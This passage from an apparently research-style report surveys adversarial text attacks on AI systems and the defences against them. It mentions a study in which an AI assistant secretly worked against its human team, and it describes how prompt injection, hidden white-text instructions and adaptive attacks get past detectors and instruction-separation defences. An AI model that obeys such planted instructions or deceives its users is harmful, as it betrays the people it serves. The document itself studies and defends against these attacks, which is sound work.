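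Others put more blame on the reader. Timothée Poisot, a biologist at the University of Montreal, told a reporter that he first thought the hidden prompts were brilliant, because reviewers who use AI aren't playing fair either. He has a point when a reviewer has promised to do the work himself, because the author loses the expert judgement he was owed, and his unpublished paper may end up with a company he never agreed to share it with. This justifies exposing the reviewer, but not demanding praise, which takes a place from another author who had nothing to do with the reviewer's behaviour.

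Job applicants are in a different position, because an employer who screens résumés with software usually hasn't promised that a person will read them. The software may also be unfair, for instance if it rejects a qualified applicant who used a different word for the same skill. She can fix that by adding the word in visible text, where a recruiter can ask her about it, so hiding the word mainly helps applicants who don't want to be questioned about the skill.

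A third view is that the system is at fault. Zhen Xiang, a computer scientist at the University of Georgia, said in The Washington Post's *Researchers are cheating peer review by hiding AI prompts in papers* that the use of AI to review papers worried him more than the few scholars who hid prompts. Sara Atito, an AI researcher who found the NeurIPS prompts in all four papers she reviewed, thinks reviewers get too much blame because they are the most visible point of failure. Conferences and employers decide how much work each reader gets, which software to use and whether a person checks its output. They can also prevent the harm more easily than anyone else, for example by screening documents first, as the Brazilian court did.

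*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* presents an economic model in which reviewers either read a paper themselves or use an AI review, which takes less effort. If AI reviews are poor and everyone uses them, the review system collapses. Manipulating the AI with hidden prompts can then help, provided the chance of detection is moderate. Only researchers with weak papers take the risk, so a discovered prompt signals a weak paper, and reviewers have a reason to read some papers themselves. The benefit disappears once AI reviews are reasonably accurate, and strict detection becomes the best policy. If King and Worthington are even roughly right about the quality of current AI reviews, the model offers little support for tolerating hidden prompts.

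Strict detection of hidden text would still miss manipulation of the visible text. In *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, Gal (2026) used software to reword the abstracts of papers, without changing the science, so that AI reviewers would rate them more highly. The strongest version of the attack succeeded about 38% of the time, and more than half the time when the AI reviewer had first recommended rejection. It raised the average rating from Google's Gemini 3 Flash by 1.31 points out of 10. It took about five minutes per paper and cost about a dollar.

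A reader sees every word of such an abstract, and the changes are hard to distinguish from ordinary editing. Punishing an author for them would be hard to do without also punishing people who just want to write more clearly. The responsibility falls mainly on whoever uses a score that depends so much on wording to decide which papers to accept.

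## What is known about the effect on public trust

Researchers often warn that adversarial attacks damage people's trust in AI. Lu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust*, write that attacks "may significantly hurt humans' trust in AI models". This is plausible, but no study appears to have measured how adversarial text attacks affect trust. The nearest evidence comes from attacks on image classifiers, experiments with wrong answers, news of software failures and general surveys about AI.

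### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, the extent to which someone expects a system, organization or writer to be accurate and honest and is willing to depend on them. Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an answer without checking it. A traveller may distrust a translation program and still rely on it because she can't read the menu herself.

Lu and colleagues, following Li, Lu and Yin's *Modeling Human Trust and Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, treat trust and reliance as separate quantities. Trust is a hidden state z, which researchers can only estimate. Reliance is a visible decision d to accept or reject the AI's recommendation. The probability of accepting it, P(d | z, s, a), depends on the person's trust, on how sure she is of her own answer (s) and on whether someone has attacked the system (a). Two people with the same trust in a system may therefore act differently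 because one is surer of her own answer.

People can trust a particular system, such as a spam filter, or the institution that uses it, such as a bank or a court. They can also trust written communication in general, expecting emails, articles and search results to be what they seem. An attack may affect one kind of trust without affecting the others. An employee whose AI assistant leaks her emails might switch to a rival product without thinking less of her employer.

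### From an attack to a loss of trust

An attack lowers trust only if it causes an error, people find out about the error, they blame the system or the institution for it, and they change what they believe or do as a result. Experiments on translation, moderation, search and AI assistants have shown that attacks cause errors, but there is much less evidence for the other steps.

People can notice a system's mistakes if they know the right answer. Lu and colleagues asked 225 people to identify birds in photographs with the help of a classifier that was 96% accurate. Each participant named the bird, saw the classifier's answer and then gave a final answer. The researchers attacked five of the first 16 photographs to make the classifier name the wrong species. They picked the five at random for some participants, and for others they picked photographs that people were likely to feel sure about.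 The last ten photographs were not attacked, and the classifier identified all of those birds correctly.

Participants who had seen the classifier fail on the easy photographs agreed with it less often on the last ten (p = 0.031). They also reported less trust, although that difference was weaker (p = 0.07). The choice of photographs explained only about 2% of the variation in either measure and did not significantly affect how often people switched from their own answer to the classifier's. The experiment had no group without attacks, so it shows which attacks reduce trust more, but not the size of the reduction.

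If text attacks work the same way, a garbled sentence in the reader's own language would damage trust more than a wrong account number in a fluent translation. The reader can see that the sentence is nonsense but has nothing to check the number against.

People can also learn about an error from the news. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) compared reactions to mistakes by algorithms and by people, mostly in government services, in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants. In one experiment, 205 participants read about a failure in the handling of disability benefits. Those who read about an algorithm's failure rated the likelihood that a different algorithm would fail at 5.32 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.84 for a different person among those who read about a human failure. The researchers found that people generalize more from an algorithm's failure because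 they regard algorithms as more alike than people.

The effect may extend to institutions. Another 200 people read that either an algorithm or an employee had failed in a police department's work to prevent child abuse. They then rated how much they would trust a police department in another state if it used an algorithm or a person for this work. Trust averaged 2.52 for a department using an algorithm and 4.02 for one using a person. But everyone had read about a failure, so some of the gap may reflect an existing dislike of algorithms in police work.

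News of an algorithm's failure also made people less willing to apply for public services than news of a person's failure did. In a representative sample of 299 Americans, the average reluctance to apply for disability benefits was 3.15 out of 7 after an algorithm's failure and 2.63 after a person's. Two further experiments, on family benefits and consumer protection, found larger differences. The experiments measured what people said they would do, and someone who needs the money may apply anyway.

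Earlier research reviewed by Longoni and colleagues found that people react less harshly to a company when an algorithm causes harm than when an employee does, because they hold the algorithm less responsible. People may therefore expect more failures from AI and still be less angry with the organization that uses it. None of the failures in Longoni's experiments involved an attacker. After an attack, people might blame the attacker, or they might blame the organization for using software that attackers could manipulate. Nobody seems to have tested which reaction is more common.

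### Attacks that nobody notices

An attack that nobody notices can't lower anyone's trust, which is a problem for the claim that imperceptible attacks erode trust. The better an attack is hidden, the less reason its victims have to doubt the system. They continue to trust a system that is wrong, and relying on it harms them.

In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how people react to wrong answers that come with convincing explanations. The 205 participants each saw 40 questions, each with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. Thirty of the answers were wrong. Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 7 and gave the main reason for their rating.

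Participants said they had relied on the explanation in about 65% of cases. Their average trust in these cases was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When they relied on their own knowledge, the averages were 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. Knowledge of the subject helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but even then their average trust in wrong answers was slightly above the middle of the scale.

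Fan and colleagues call the difference between trust in the wrong answers and trust in the right ones the trust miscalibration gap:

ΔT = average trust in wrong answers − average trust in right answers

In the cases where people went by the explanation, trust was 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones, a gap (ΔT) of −0.06. The gap should be strongly negative if people can tell that an answer is wrong. The researchers also compared 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout. The most persuasive, which used citations or statistics in a neutral tone, had a gap of +0.91, so people trusted its wrong answers more than the right ones. With so many combinations, chance probably accounts for part of that result.

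The attacker in this experiment controlled the explanation, but someone who only inserts a few invisible characters into a text does not. An attacker who can plant instructions for an AI assistant comes closer to that control, because the assistant may then write a fluent justification for the false answer. Fan and colleagues also found that trust fell gradually when participants repeatedly detected wrong answers, and that it recovered after a run of correct ones. Participants' overall trust in AI was about the same after the study as before, although a minority lost trust. The session took 45 minutes on average, so these results provide little evidence about what happens over months.

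Some attackers benefit from their victims' trust and have a reason to preserve it. In *Learning to Lie* (2025), teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant that was secretly working against them. The assistant learned to predict how the team's trust in it would change, and used those predictions to steer the team towards worse decisions. But an attacker who wants people to abandon a system needs them to notice its mistakes. Lu and colleagues designed a method for choosing the best moments for such attacks, but tested it only on simulated users.

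Publicity may affect trust more than the harm itself does. The EchoLeak vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot made news even though no customer is known to have lost data. A data theft that nobody discovered would not have damaged Copilot's reputation.

### What the surveys measure

Surveys show that many people distrust AI and use it anyway. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), 66% used AI with some regularity but only 46% were willing to trust it, so at least 20% used it without being willing to trust it. However, each person answered questions about either AI in general or one of three specific uses, such as healthcare or hiring, so some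 may have distrusted AI in hiring while trusting the chatbot they used every day.

In the 17 countries also surveyed in late 2022, trust in AI fell while use grew. The two surveys questioned different people, so they show a general trend but not how any individual's opinion changed. Sixty-six percent of employees said they relied on AI output at work without evaluating its accuracy, so a fall in trust doesn't necessarily make people more careful.

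The same contrast appears in search. Pew Research Center's *Americans have mixed feelings about AI summaries in search results* reports on an August 2025 survey of 5,153 US adults. Of those who had seen AI summaries, 53% had at least some trust in them, but only 6% trusted them a lot. Pew had also analysed 900 adults' browsing records from March 2025. Library Learning Space (2025) reports that people clicked on fewer results when a page had an AI summary, and very rarely opened the sources the summary cited. Yet in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, many respondents said they verified AI answers, especially on health or politics. They may run a new search instead of opening the cited pages, or check less often than they say.

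Trust in institutions and in published information is also low. In a Pew survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence that companies would develop it responsibly (The Next Web, 2026). Worldwide, 37% of people trust the news, according to the Reuters Institute's latest *Digital News Report* (Press Gazette, 2026), which the University of Oxford (2026) describes as a ten-year low. About a fifth trust chatbots' answers, and in Britain only 6% do.

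People who already get news from chatbots are more trusting. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* (2026) reports that 44% of active users trust chatbots for news, and only 4% regularly click through to the original sources. Weekly use of chatbots for news rose from 7% to 10%.

None of these figures measures the effect of text attacks alone. People may distrust AI because of ordinary errors, fears for their jobs or dislike of the companies that make it, and most have probably never heard of homoglyphs, the lookalike characters used in some text attacks.

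### Whether lower trust is a harm

People who lose trust in an unreliable system are correcting a mistake. An attack usually exploits an existing weakness, and a company that keeps its customers' trust by hiding that weakness leaves them exposed. Someone who learns that an invisible character can alter a translated account number has good reason to confirm the number by telephone. People's trust also depends to some extent on how well a system performs. *Position* (2025), a paper on attacks against systems that people and AI operate together, cites research in which people trusted AI more as its predictions became more accurate and hesitated to use it after it made errors.

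The best argument on the other side is that people lose trust in the wrong systems, or lose too much trust. In Longoni's experiments, one agency's faulty software made people expect failures from systems elsewhere, even though those systems may have nothing in common with it. Someone who then decides not to apply for a benefit loses money because of a fault in a program that would never have handled her case. In the bird experiment, the classifier was always right on the last ten photographs, so anyone who rejected its answer on those made a mistake.

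Suppose an assistant answers 95% of questions correctly and its user would get 80% right alone. If she stops using it after reading about an attack, her error rate rises from 5% to 20%. But if strangers can plant instructions in her incoming email that make half of the assistant's summaries false, she should stop relying on it for email. Losing trust in the assistant is justified for tasks where it is vulnerable, but harms her if it spreads to tasks the assistant does better than she does.

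People don't seem to distinguish reliable AI answers from unreliable ones well without help. In an experiment with 4,927 US adults, Li and Aral (2025, *Human Trust in AI Search*) found that links to sources raised trust in AI answers just as much when the links were broken or invented as when they were valid. Coloured highlighting showing the AI's confidence in each passage lowered trust whether the confidence was high or low.

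Longoni and colleagues found that people generalized more from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, but not when they learned that a human oversaw the algorithm. Pointing out how much algorithms differ had a similar effect. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes experiments in which members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses with advice from an AI. The AI gave reasons for its advice when the user's trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% and improved the accuracy of decisions by up to 20%. Both too little and too much trust led to bad decisions, so we can't treat a fall in trust as damage without evidence about how reliable the system was.

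### Suspicion of honest writers

Lower trust in writing also harms people who have cheated nobody. One conference reviewer at first marked a paper for rejection because he thought its authors had hidden a prompt in it, but the organizers had put it there. Such mistakes become more likely as readers learn about hidden text and begin to look for it.

If 10 of 1,000 messages were altered and readers were as suspicious as the participants in the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, they would suspect about 6 altered messages and 212 unaltered ones. People reading ordinary mail aren't looking for altered texts, so they would probably suspect fewer. But even if readers were much less suspicious, they would still suspect more honest writers than cheats, because there are far more honest writers.

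Suspicion about a text's origin can lower trust in accurate information. Li and Aral showed participants the same answer, labelled as AI-generated for some and as ordinary search results for others. On average, people trusted the answer less and were less willing to share it when they believed AI had produced it. An honest author wrongly suspected of using AI could also lose credibility, although Li and Aral told participants where the text came from and did not test suspicion alone.

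Much of the current suspicion concerns machine-written text, which is a separate problem from hidden changes, though a reader who distrusts an email may not distinguish between the two. *Machine Generated Text* (Crothers, Japkowicz and Viktor, 2022) surveys how people can abuse machine-written text, including the effects on trust, but excludes adversarial text attacks.

Wary readers may rely on names they know. According to the University of Oxford's summary of the *Digital News Report*, people still largely trust the news providers most familiar to them. If readers treat emails, job applications and scientific papers the same way, established writers will lose little trust, but honest newcomers will find it harder to get a fair reading.

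## Defences and what they cost

A text usually passes through several programs before a model processes it or an assistant acts on it, and a defender can intervene at each stage. Cleaning the text early on works well against altered characters. It is much less effective against instructions in ordinary words, which a defender can contain only by controlling what the software does with them. Defences also have drawbacks, which often affect people who gain little from them, such as those who write in non-Latin scripts or depend on a screen reader.

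### Normalization

Normalization converts a text to a standard form before other programs process it. Microsoft advises email services to "normalize before you match". If an invisible character splits "funding" into "fun" and "ding", a filter will find the word only if it removes the character before searching. Microsoft also recommends normalizing emails before an AI assistant receives them, because this deletes instructions written in tag characters.

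Boucher expects that removing a standard set of invisible characters would be enough for many applications, since these characters mostly affect formatting. But the set has to be complete. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, removes every character that Unicode classes as "format", including zero-width characters, direction controls and tag characters. Variation selectors are in another class, so a program that removed only format characters would miss the ones Zhuo's team inserted into mathematics problems.

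Deleting a direction control doesn't always help. In Boucher's account number example, a program that deletes the control just before translation still passes 4321 to the model, although the person saw 1234. Boucher suggests deleting it before the text reaches the screen, so that the person also sees 4321, or applying the control and storing the digits as they appear. The second method needs care. Unicode stores Hebrew and Arabic in reading order, so a program that saved every line as it appears from left to right would store Hebrew words backwards.

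Boucher considers homoglyphs perhaps the hardest of the four changes to defend against. Unicode's normalization forms convert the full-width Latin letters of East Asian typesetting into ordinary ones, but leave the Cyrillic "а" unchanged because it is a different letter. Some of these forms also turn "10²" into "102". Unicode's table of confusable characters links the Cyrillic letter to the Latin one, but it is meant for testing whether two names look alike. It replaces "m" with "rn" and the digit 1 with the letter "l", so running whole documents through it would damage ordinary English and many account numbers.

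Developers therefore write shorter tables of their own. *Baszta* (2026), a study of a safety classifier for Polish, used one for Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes. On 520 prompts, the table reduced the share of the classifier's decisions that homoglyphs changed from 5.5% to zero. However, the developers had made the replacements in this test themselves. The defence would miss any look-alike not in their table, and Alexander's team has shown that an attacker can search for unusual ones. Tables for foreign letters also don't help with look-alikes inside one alphabet, such as "l" and "I".

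### How much accuracy normalization restores

In *Adversarial Text Normalization*, Bitton, Pavlova and Evtimov (2022) measured how cleaning up altered text affects hate-speech classifiers. Their program removes characters that split words, replaces look-alike characters and restores common censored words, such as those with asterisks in the middle. They tested it on 4,120 texts from a collection that people had written to mislead classifiers. The table gives the scores, out of 100, of a classifier that had already been trained on several rounds of such texts.

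| Change to the text | Without normalization | With normalization |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Zero-width characters | 46.9 | 80.4 |
| Look-alikes from elsewhere in Unicode | 59.3 | 79.1 |
| Decorative fonts | 50.4 | 78.9 |
| Added punctuation | 50.7 | 56.4 |
| Added spaces | 45.8 | 52.1 |
| Keyboard look-alikes, such as "@" for "a" | 56.2 | 56.2 |
| Typing errors | 61.8 | 61.7 |

Normalization repaired the encoding changes almost completely but did not help with typing errors. A program can delete a zero-width character without understanding the word around it, but it can't correct a misspelling as easily.

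The team then asked security specialists to write hateful texts that would get past the classifiers. For half of the session, the specialists had the normalizer's code. On the resulting 98 texts, normalization raised the average score of five classifiers from 39.5 to 41.3, because many of the texts contained misspellings and keyboard look-alikes that the normalizer didn't cover. This gain of less than two points is very small, although Bitton and colleagues describe it as sufficient. Normalization is still useful because it forces attackers to use other methods, such as misspellings, which readers can see and report.

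The program processed about 77 texts a second on one server. A service with the 500 million daily requests that Perspective received at its peak would need about 75 such servers, if its texts were of similar length and arrived evenly. Developers can also update a normalizer quickly by writing one more function when a new trick appears, whereas updating a model means collecting examples, retraining it and deploying the new version. However, the program covers only English, and normalization is much harder in some other languages.

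### The cost to other scripts

The Persian for "I want", *mikhāham*, has a zero-width non-joiner after the prefix *mi-*. If a defence deletes this invisible character, the letters on either side join up and the word is misspelled. The misspelling is then unusual in the model's training data if the model was trained on correct Persian, just as an English word becomes unusual when an attacker inserts invisible characters into it. In several Indian scripts, including the one used for Hindi, joiners and non-joiners control whether neighbouring consonants merge into a single shape.

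A program that deletes every invisible character damages Persian text, which needs some of them. A more careful program deletes them between Latin letters, where they normally have no effect, and keeps them where the script needs them. This gives Persian speakers weaker protection, because an attacker who writes in Persian can add extra ones.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* splits accented letters into a letter and a mark, then deletes the mark. This does little harm in English, but it would turn the Polish *sąd* ("court") into *sad* ("orchard"). *Baszta* leaves Polish accents alone and doesn't try to restore missing ones, so its normalizer doesn't protect against users who leave them out.

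Boucher points out that multilingual writers often mix scripts within a sentence but rarely within a word. He therefore suggests replacing the odd letters in a mixed word with look-alikes from its main script, or stopping and raising an alarm. This would catch the altered "paypal" without changing ordinary Russian words. It would also raise an alarm at the Japanese word for T-shirt, which starts with a Latin "T", and at "μg" (microgram), which starts with a Greek letter.

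The flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales caused Microsoft's first false alarms, because its first search rule reported every email with an invisible tag character. The Welsh flag is stored as a black flag followed by tag versions of the letters "gbwls" and a closing tag, so a program that deleted all tag characters would turn it into a plain black flag. An exception for the flags, like the one Microsoft added, should match only their exact sequences, because otherwise an attacker could add a flag to get a message past the check.

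Removing invisible characters can also destroy copyright holders' evidence that a model was trained on their texts. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* describes a test that relies on invisible marks in the texts. It detected 96.7% of the cases in which a model had been trained on marked texts, with no false alarms. A program that strips zero-width characters would erase the marks. However, they survived six standard pipelines for cleaning training data, and ChatGPT, Le Chat and DeepSeek did not filter them out, so an attacker's invisible characters would probably have got through too.

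### Reading the text from an image

A defender can render the text as an image and use optical character recognition (OCR) to read it back, instead of repairing characters one by one. Invisible characters don't show in the image, so OCR leaves them out, and reordered digits come out as they appear on the screen. A look-alike usually comes out as the more common letter. The defender can add this step in front of an existing model without retraining it.

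Boucher tested the OCR defence, which draws each text as an image and reads it back, on the altered sentences he had made for an English-to-French translation model, 500 for each of his four types of change. It stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most of those that used homoglyphs. But OCR sometimes misread unaltered sentences, which lowered the quality score for their translations by 6.2%. A company that used the defence on every text would give its honest users slightly worse results, and would have to pay for drawing and reading each text.

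Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023), in *When Vision Fails*, attacked the OCR defence with accents. Unicode has 256 combining marks, which add an accent to whatever letter comes before them. The researchers used differential evolution, the search method from Boucher's earlier attacks, to add up to five marks where they would do the most damage. With OCR in front of it, IBM's toxicity classifier classified 87.6% of unaltered texts correctly, but it did worse than chance on texts with two marks and classified only 31.8% correctly with five.

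Models that work directly from images of text were no safer. One such model's score for translating German into English fell from 57.9 to 24.5. The attack also worked on a question-answering model that reads code points instead of tokens, lowering its score from 67.6 to 5.0.

People can see these marks, so the attacker gives up invisibility. The researchers asked 194 Americans whether texts with added marks were toxic. On the six texts that the classifier had misjudged, between 93.8% and 99.0% of participants answered correctly. The researchers had picked short, fairly mild sentences by hand. They didn't ask whether the marks looked suspicious, though a user who wants to post an insult may not care if they do.

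Boucher and colleagues recommend deleting combining marks before drawing the text, and say this completely stops the attack. The rule leaves most French text intact because it doesn't delete accents that Unicode stores together with a letter as one character, such as "é". The researchers didn't test whether an attacker could use such letters instead. The rule also can't protect against marks that are already printed on paper. The researchers warn that lawyers who must disclose documents could print them with added marks, so that the other side's OCR produces text nobody can search.

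A defender who uses OCR must also choose a font, an image size and where to divide a long text, all of which affect the result. If a division falls inside a word, for example, the program may misread that word.

### Training on altered text

Developers can also teach a model to cope with altered text by adding correctly labelled examples of it to the training data. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) describes a typical method. The researchers altered about 10% of the characters in 30% of the training samples. They also made small changes to the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, in the direction that would most increase the model's error. But the character changes were random, so they prepared the model more for damaged text than for a determined attacker.

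Training of this kind can help a lot against attacks the developers expect. In a 2025 contest to detect machine-written text, the teams knew which attacks they would face and had the code that generated them. *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025) reports that the two best teams detected 97.7% of the machine-written texts. But the detection rate for texts with homoglyphs was 49.2%, the lowest for any attack, and the organizers concluded that homoglyphs were hard to resist without normalization. The next hardest attacks were synonyms and paraphrases, at around 61%, and normalization can't undo either of them.

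The gains carry over only partly to attacks missing from the training data. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* altered 10% of the spam messages in its training data, using either inserted characters or invisible ones. The retrained model also resisted related changes to Latin letters, but it was still vulnerable to homoglyphs. The paper suggests this is because homoglyphs replace letters with ones from another script.

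Further rounds of training on misleading texts raised the score of Bitton's classifiers from 57.8 to 80.3 but did not prepare them for zero-width characters. Bitton and colleagues therefore recommend normalizing text to counter changed characters and retraining classifiers to counter changed wording.

Developers who combine normalization with training on altered examples have to apply each at the right stage. An earlier version of the *DeBERTa-ConPara* detector normalized its training data as well as the texts it checked, which removed the altered examples the model was supposed to learn from. The later version trains on texts that haven't been normalized and applies normalization only when it is in use.

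### Rare characters as a warning

An altered text often contains characters that are rare in ordinary mail. Microsoft recommends treating tag characters as a strong warning sign unless they form one of the three flag emoji. This helps most when an attacker has made a message look harmless in every other way. The check has to run before normalization removes these characters, or the system has to record what was removed.

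A filter that treated every non-joiner or direction control as suspicious would unfairly give worse scores to people who write in Persian, Arabic or Hebrew, many of whom need these characters. People can also copy invisible characters from a website without knowing it. A filter can reduce these errors by checking whether a character has a purpose where it occurs, and by combining the warning with other evidence, such as the sender's record.

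### Finding hidden words

None of these character checks catches white letters on a white page, because the stored characters are ordinary. Normalization has nothing to remove, and a count of rare characters finds none. The instructions in the EchoLeak email were visible, and the Grok attack used an encrypted string that became readable only after the assistant decrypted it.

A defender can find hidden words by comparing the text a program extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. Zhang and colleagues found that this was more accurate for résumés than a simple search for tiny or faint letters, but needed far more resources. A company could run the simple search on every file and the full comparison only on the most important ones, but it would then miss any hidden words that the simple search overlooks in the remaining files.

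Some hidden text is useful. Scanned documents often have an invisible text layer that makes them searchable, and screen readers depend on text that describes images. Deleting everything invisible would make such documents less useful to blind people. A program can instead check whether the hidden words match the page, keep those that do and show the rest to the user. This check would have exposed the prompts hidden in scientific papers, but it would not catch an instruction in plain view.

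### Separating instructions from data

Many defences are meant to make a model treat a document only as material to work on. One method, called spotlighting, uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest. Another repeats the user's request after the document. Developers can also train a model to ignore instructions in documents, or have a second model check each text for injections.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get around a model's safety rules. The studies that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but many had used fixed lists of known attacks or search programs that didn't adapt to the defence. Nasr's team designed its attacks for each defence. In one method, a search program repeatedly tried a set of attack texts,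 scored the results and had a language model rewrite the best texts.

Adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against spotlighting and repeating the user's request, known attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adapted ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%. Many of the successful attacks presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required.

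Nasr and colleagues tested four detectors. Three let through more than 90% of the attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. They also found that combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 1% should get past both, but an attacker who can test against both will look for texts that neither detects. Stricter settings would catch more attacks but also block more harmless messages.

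One defence ran the assistant twice, the second time with a harmless request to summarize the material it had collected. If the assistant tried to take the same action both times, the program flagged the material as containing an injection. Attacks written without knowledge of this defence succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks adapted to it succeeded 95% of the time. The adapted text told the assistant to behave normally if its task was to summarize.

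These rates don't predict how often an ordinary criminal would succeed. The researchers allowed themselves a great deal of computing power, and their program received the detectors' confidence scores, whereas someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually can't see why an attempt failed. But more than 500 people with limited information about the defences also competed to break them. On a selection of the tests, the participants together succeeded in every case, while the search program succeeded in 69%.

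*AutoDojo* (2026) tested an attacker that improves its texts with only a small number of queries to a language model. When PIGuard protected OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, it blocked every attack on a fixed list, but 28.0% of the adapted attacks succeeded. The study covered five models and six sets of tasks, and found that some defences still gave protection, especially those that rely on the design of the whole system.

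### Limiting what an assistant can do

Some defences let the model only propose an action, such as sending an email, and a separate program allows or blocks it. An attacker's email may cause the model to request a file transfer, but the program applies a fixed rule and doesn't follow instructions in that email. For example, the rule might forbid sending anything to a new address after the assistant has processed a message from outside the company. This defence doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

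The program must track where each piece of text came from. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the usual division, in which the program treats the developer's instructions and what the user types as trusted, and everything else as untrusted, including emails, web pages, files, saved memories and the output of other AI agents. The paper notes that trust in the user's input can be misplaced. The prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons are an example.

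Restrictions also fail if the defender overlooks a route by which data can leave, as Microsoft did with the Teams service in EchoLeak. The safest course is to remove one of the three conditions for data theft, for instance by giving an assistant that browses the web no access to private files. This makes the assistant less convenient to use. For example, an assistant that can't send anything after reading an outside email can't forward a customer's order to the warehouse.

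The company can instead have the assistant ask a person before it acts. Confirmation was not among the 12 defences that Nasr's team tested. It probably works best for rare and serious actions, such as payments, because people who have to approve dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. The program should normalize the recipient and content, then display both exactly in the request. Otherwise a reordered account number could deceive the person approving it. Confirmation also doesn't protect against actions that don't trigger it, such as the browser loading an image, which is how the data left in EchoLeak.

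### Two messages, layer by layer

Suppose an employee receives two emails. One warns that her PayPal account is locked and links to a fake login page. The sender has replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same. The other looks like a supplier's price list, but the sender has added a paragraph in white text instructing her AI assistant to find recent invoices and send them to an outside address. The table shows how each defence handles the two emails, assuming they reach it unaltered.

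| Defence | PayPal email with a homoglyph | Price list with white text |
|---|---|---|
| Check for rare characters | Finds a Cyrillic letter in a Latin word | Finds nothing unusual |
| Normalization | Restores the Latin "a" | Changes nothing |
| Drawing the text and reading it back | Probably returns "paypal" | Returns the price list without the white paragraph |
| Classifier trained on altered text | May recognize phishing despite the odd letter | May pass it, since altered spelling is not the problem |
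| Comparison of visible and extracted text | Finds at most one different letter | Finds the hidden paragraph |
| Separation of instructions from data | Has no effect, because the email targets a person | Makes the assistant less likely to obey, unless the attacker has adapted the wording |
| Limits on the assistant's actions | Have no effect on a link she clicks herself | Block a message to an unknown address |
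| Confirmation by a person | Has no effect, because the assistant takes no action | Lets her refuse to send the invoices |

Restoring the letter doesn't prove that the PayPal email is fraudulent, since genuine emails from the company contain the same word. The filter still has to examine the sender and the link. The hidden instructions in the price list never reach the assistant if it receives only the text that OCR has read from the image. But if that text goes only to the spam filter and the assistant receives the original email, the limits on its actions and the employee's refusal may be all that protects the invoices.

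## Whether text robustness is a security duty

Developers usually judge a text model by its average accuracy, while security engineers judge it by how much damage an attacker could do. The same model can score well on one measure and badly on the other. The measure a company chooses affects how it tests the model, how it treats reports of flaws and who bears the losses when the model fails.

### Average and worst-case error

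Let f be a filter, x a text and y its correct label. The average error is the probability that the filter mislabels an ordinary text:

average error = P(f(x) ≠ y)

An attacker can try any change p within his perturbation budget b, and he needs only one that works. The worst-case error is therefore the probability that at least one such change defeats the filter:

worst-case error = P(f(p(x)) ≠ y for some p with dist(x, p(x)) ≤ b)

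The worst-case error can't be lower than the average error, because the attacker may leave the text unchanged. Most researchers use a version of the worst-case measure. According to *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they call a model robust if it still labels a certain percentage of test items correctly after an attacker has modified them.

Suppose a filter receives 10,000 emails, 1,000 of them phishing. It blocks 150 legitimate emails by mistake and misses 50 phishing emails. Those 200 errors give it an accuracy of 98%. Suppose also that a few well-placed invisible characters would get 900 of the phishing emails through. The filter misses 5% of ordinary phishing emails, but it would miss 90% if the senders added those characters.

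The problem might not show up in the company's statistics. If only ten of the phishing emails came from a sender who searched for such changes, the filter would miss about nine of them, and its overall accuracy would fall from 98% to 97.9%. But that sender could use the same changes in a million emails the next day. Ordinary errors don't multiply like this, because nobody is looking for them.

### The comparison with ordinary software

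Programmers have long had to treat input from strangers as potentially hostile. A web form open to SQL injection is insecure even if it handles every ordinary name correctly, because anyone who types the right database command can make it fail. The usual remedy is to sanitize the input by checking or converting it before the rest of the program uses it.

Invisible characters and direction controls are much like unsanitized input, since a short program can find or remove most of them before they reach a model. The comparison is weaker for changes in wording, because a programmer can specify which characters a database will treat as commands, but no rule separates a harmless synonym from one that misleads a classifier. Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025), in *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, point out that a flaw may be inherent in a model or too expensive to remove by retraining. The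 developer may then only be able to warn users so that they can limit the risk, though an opponent can still exploit the flaw.

### The objection that real attackers use simpler methods

Many laboratory attacks use gradients, calculations from a model's internal parameters that show which change will raise its error fastest. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that actual attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not prioritised defences against laboratory attacks.

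When Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) presented the paper, they reported searching the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and finding no incident caused by adversarial examples. They also conducted the study, cited by NIST, of a phishing-page detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about 9,000 samples, but the vast majority were unlike anything in its training data.

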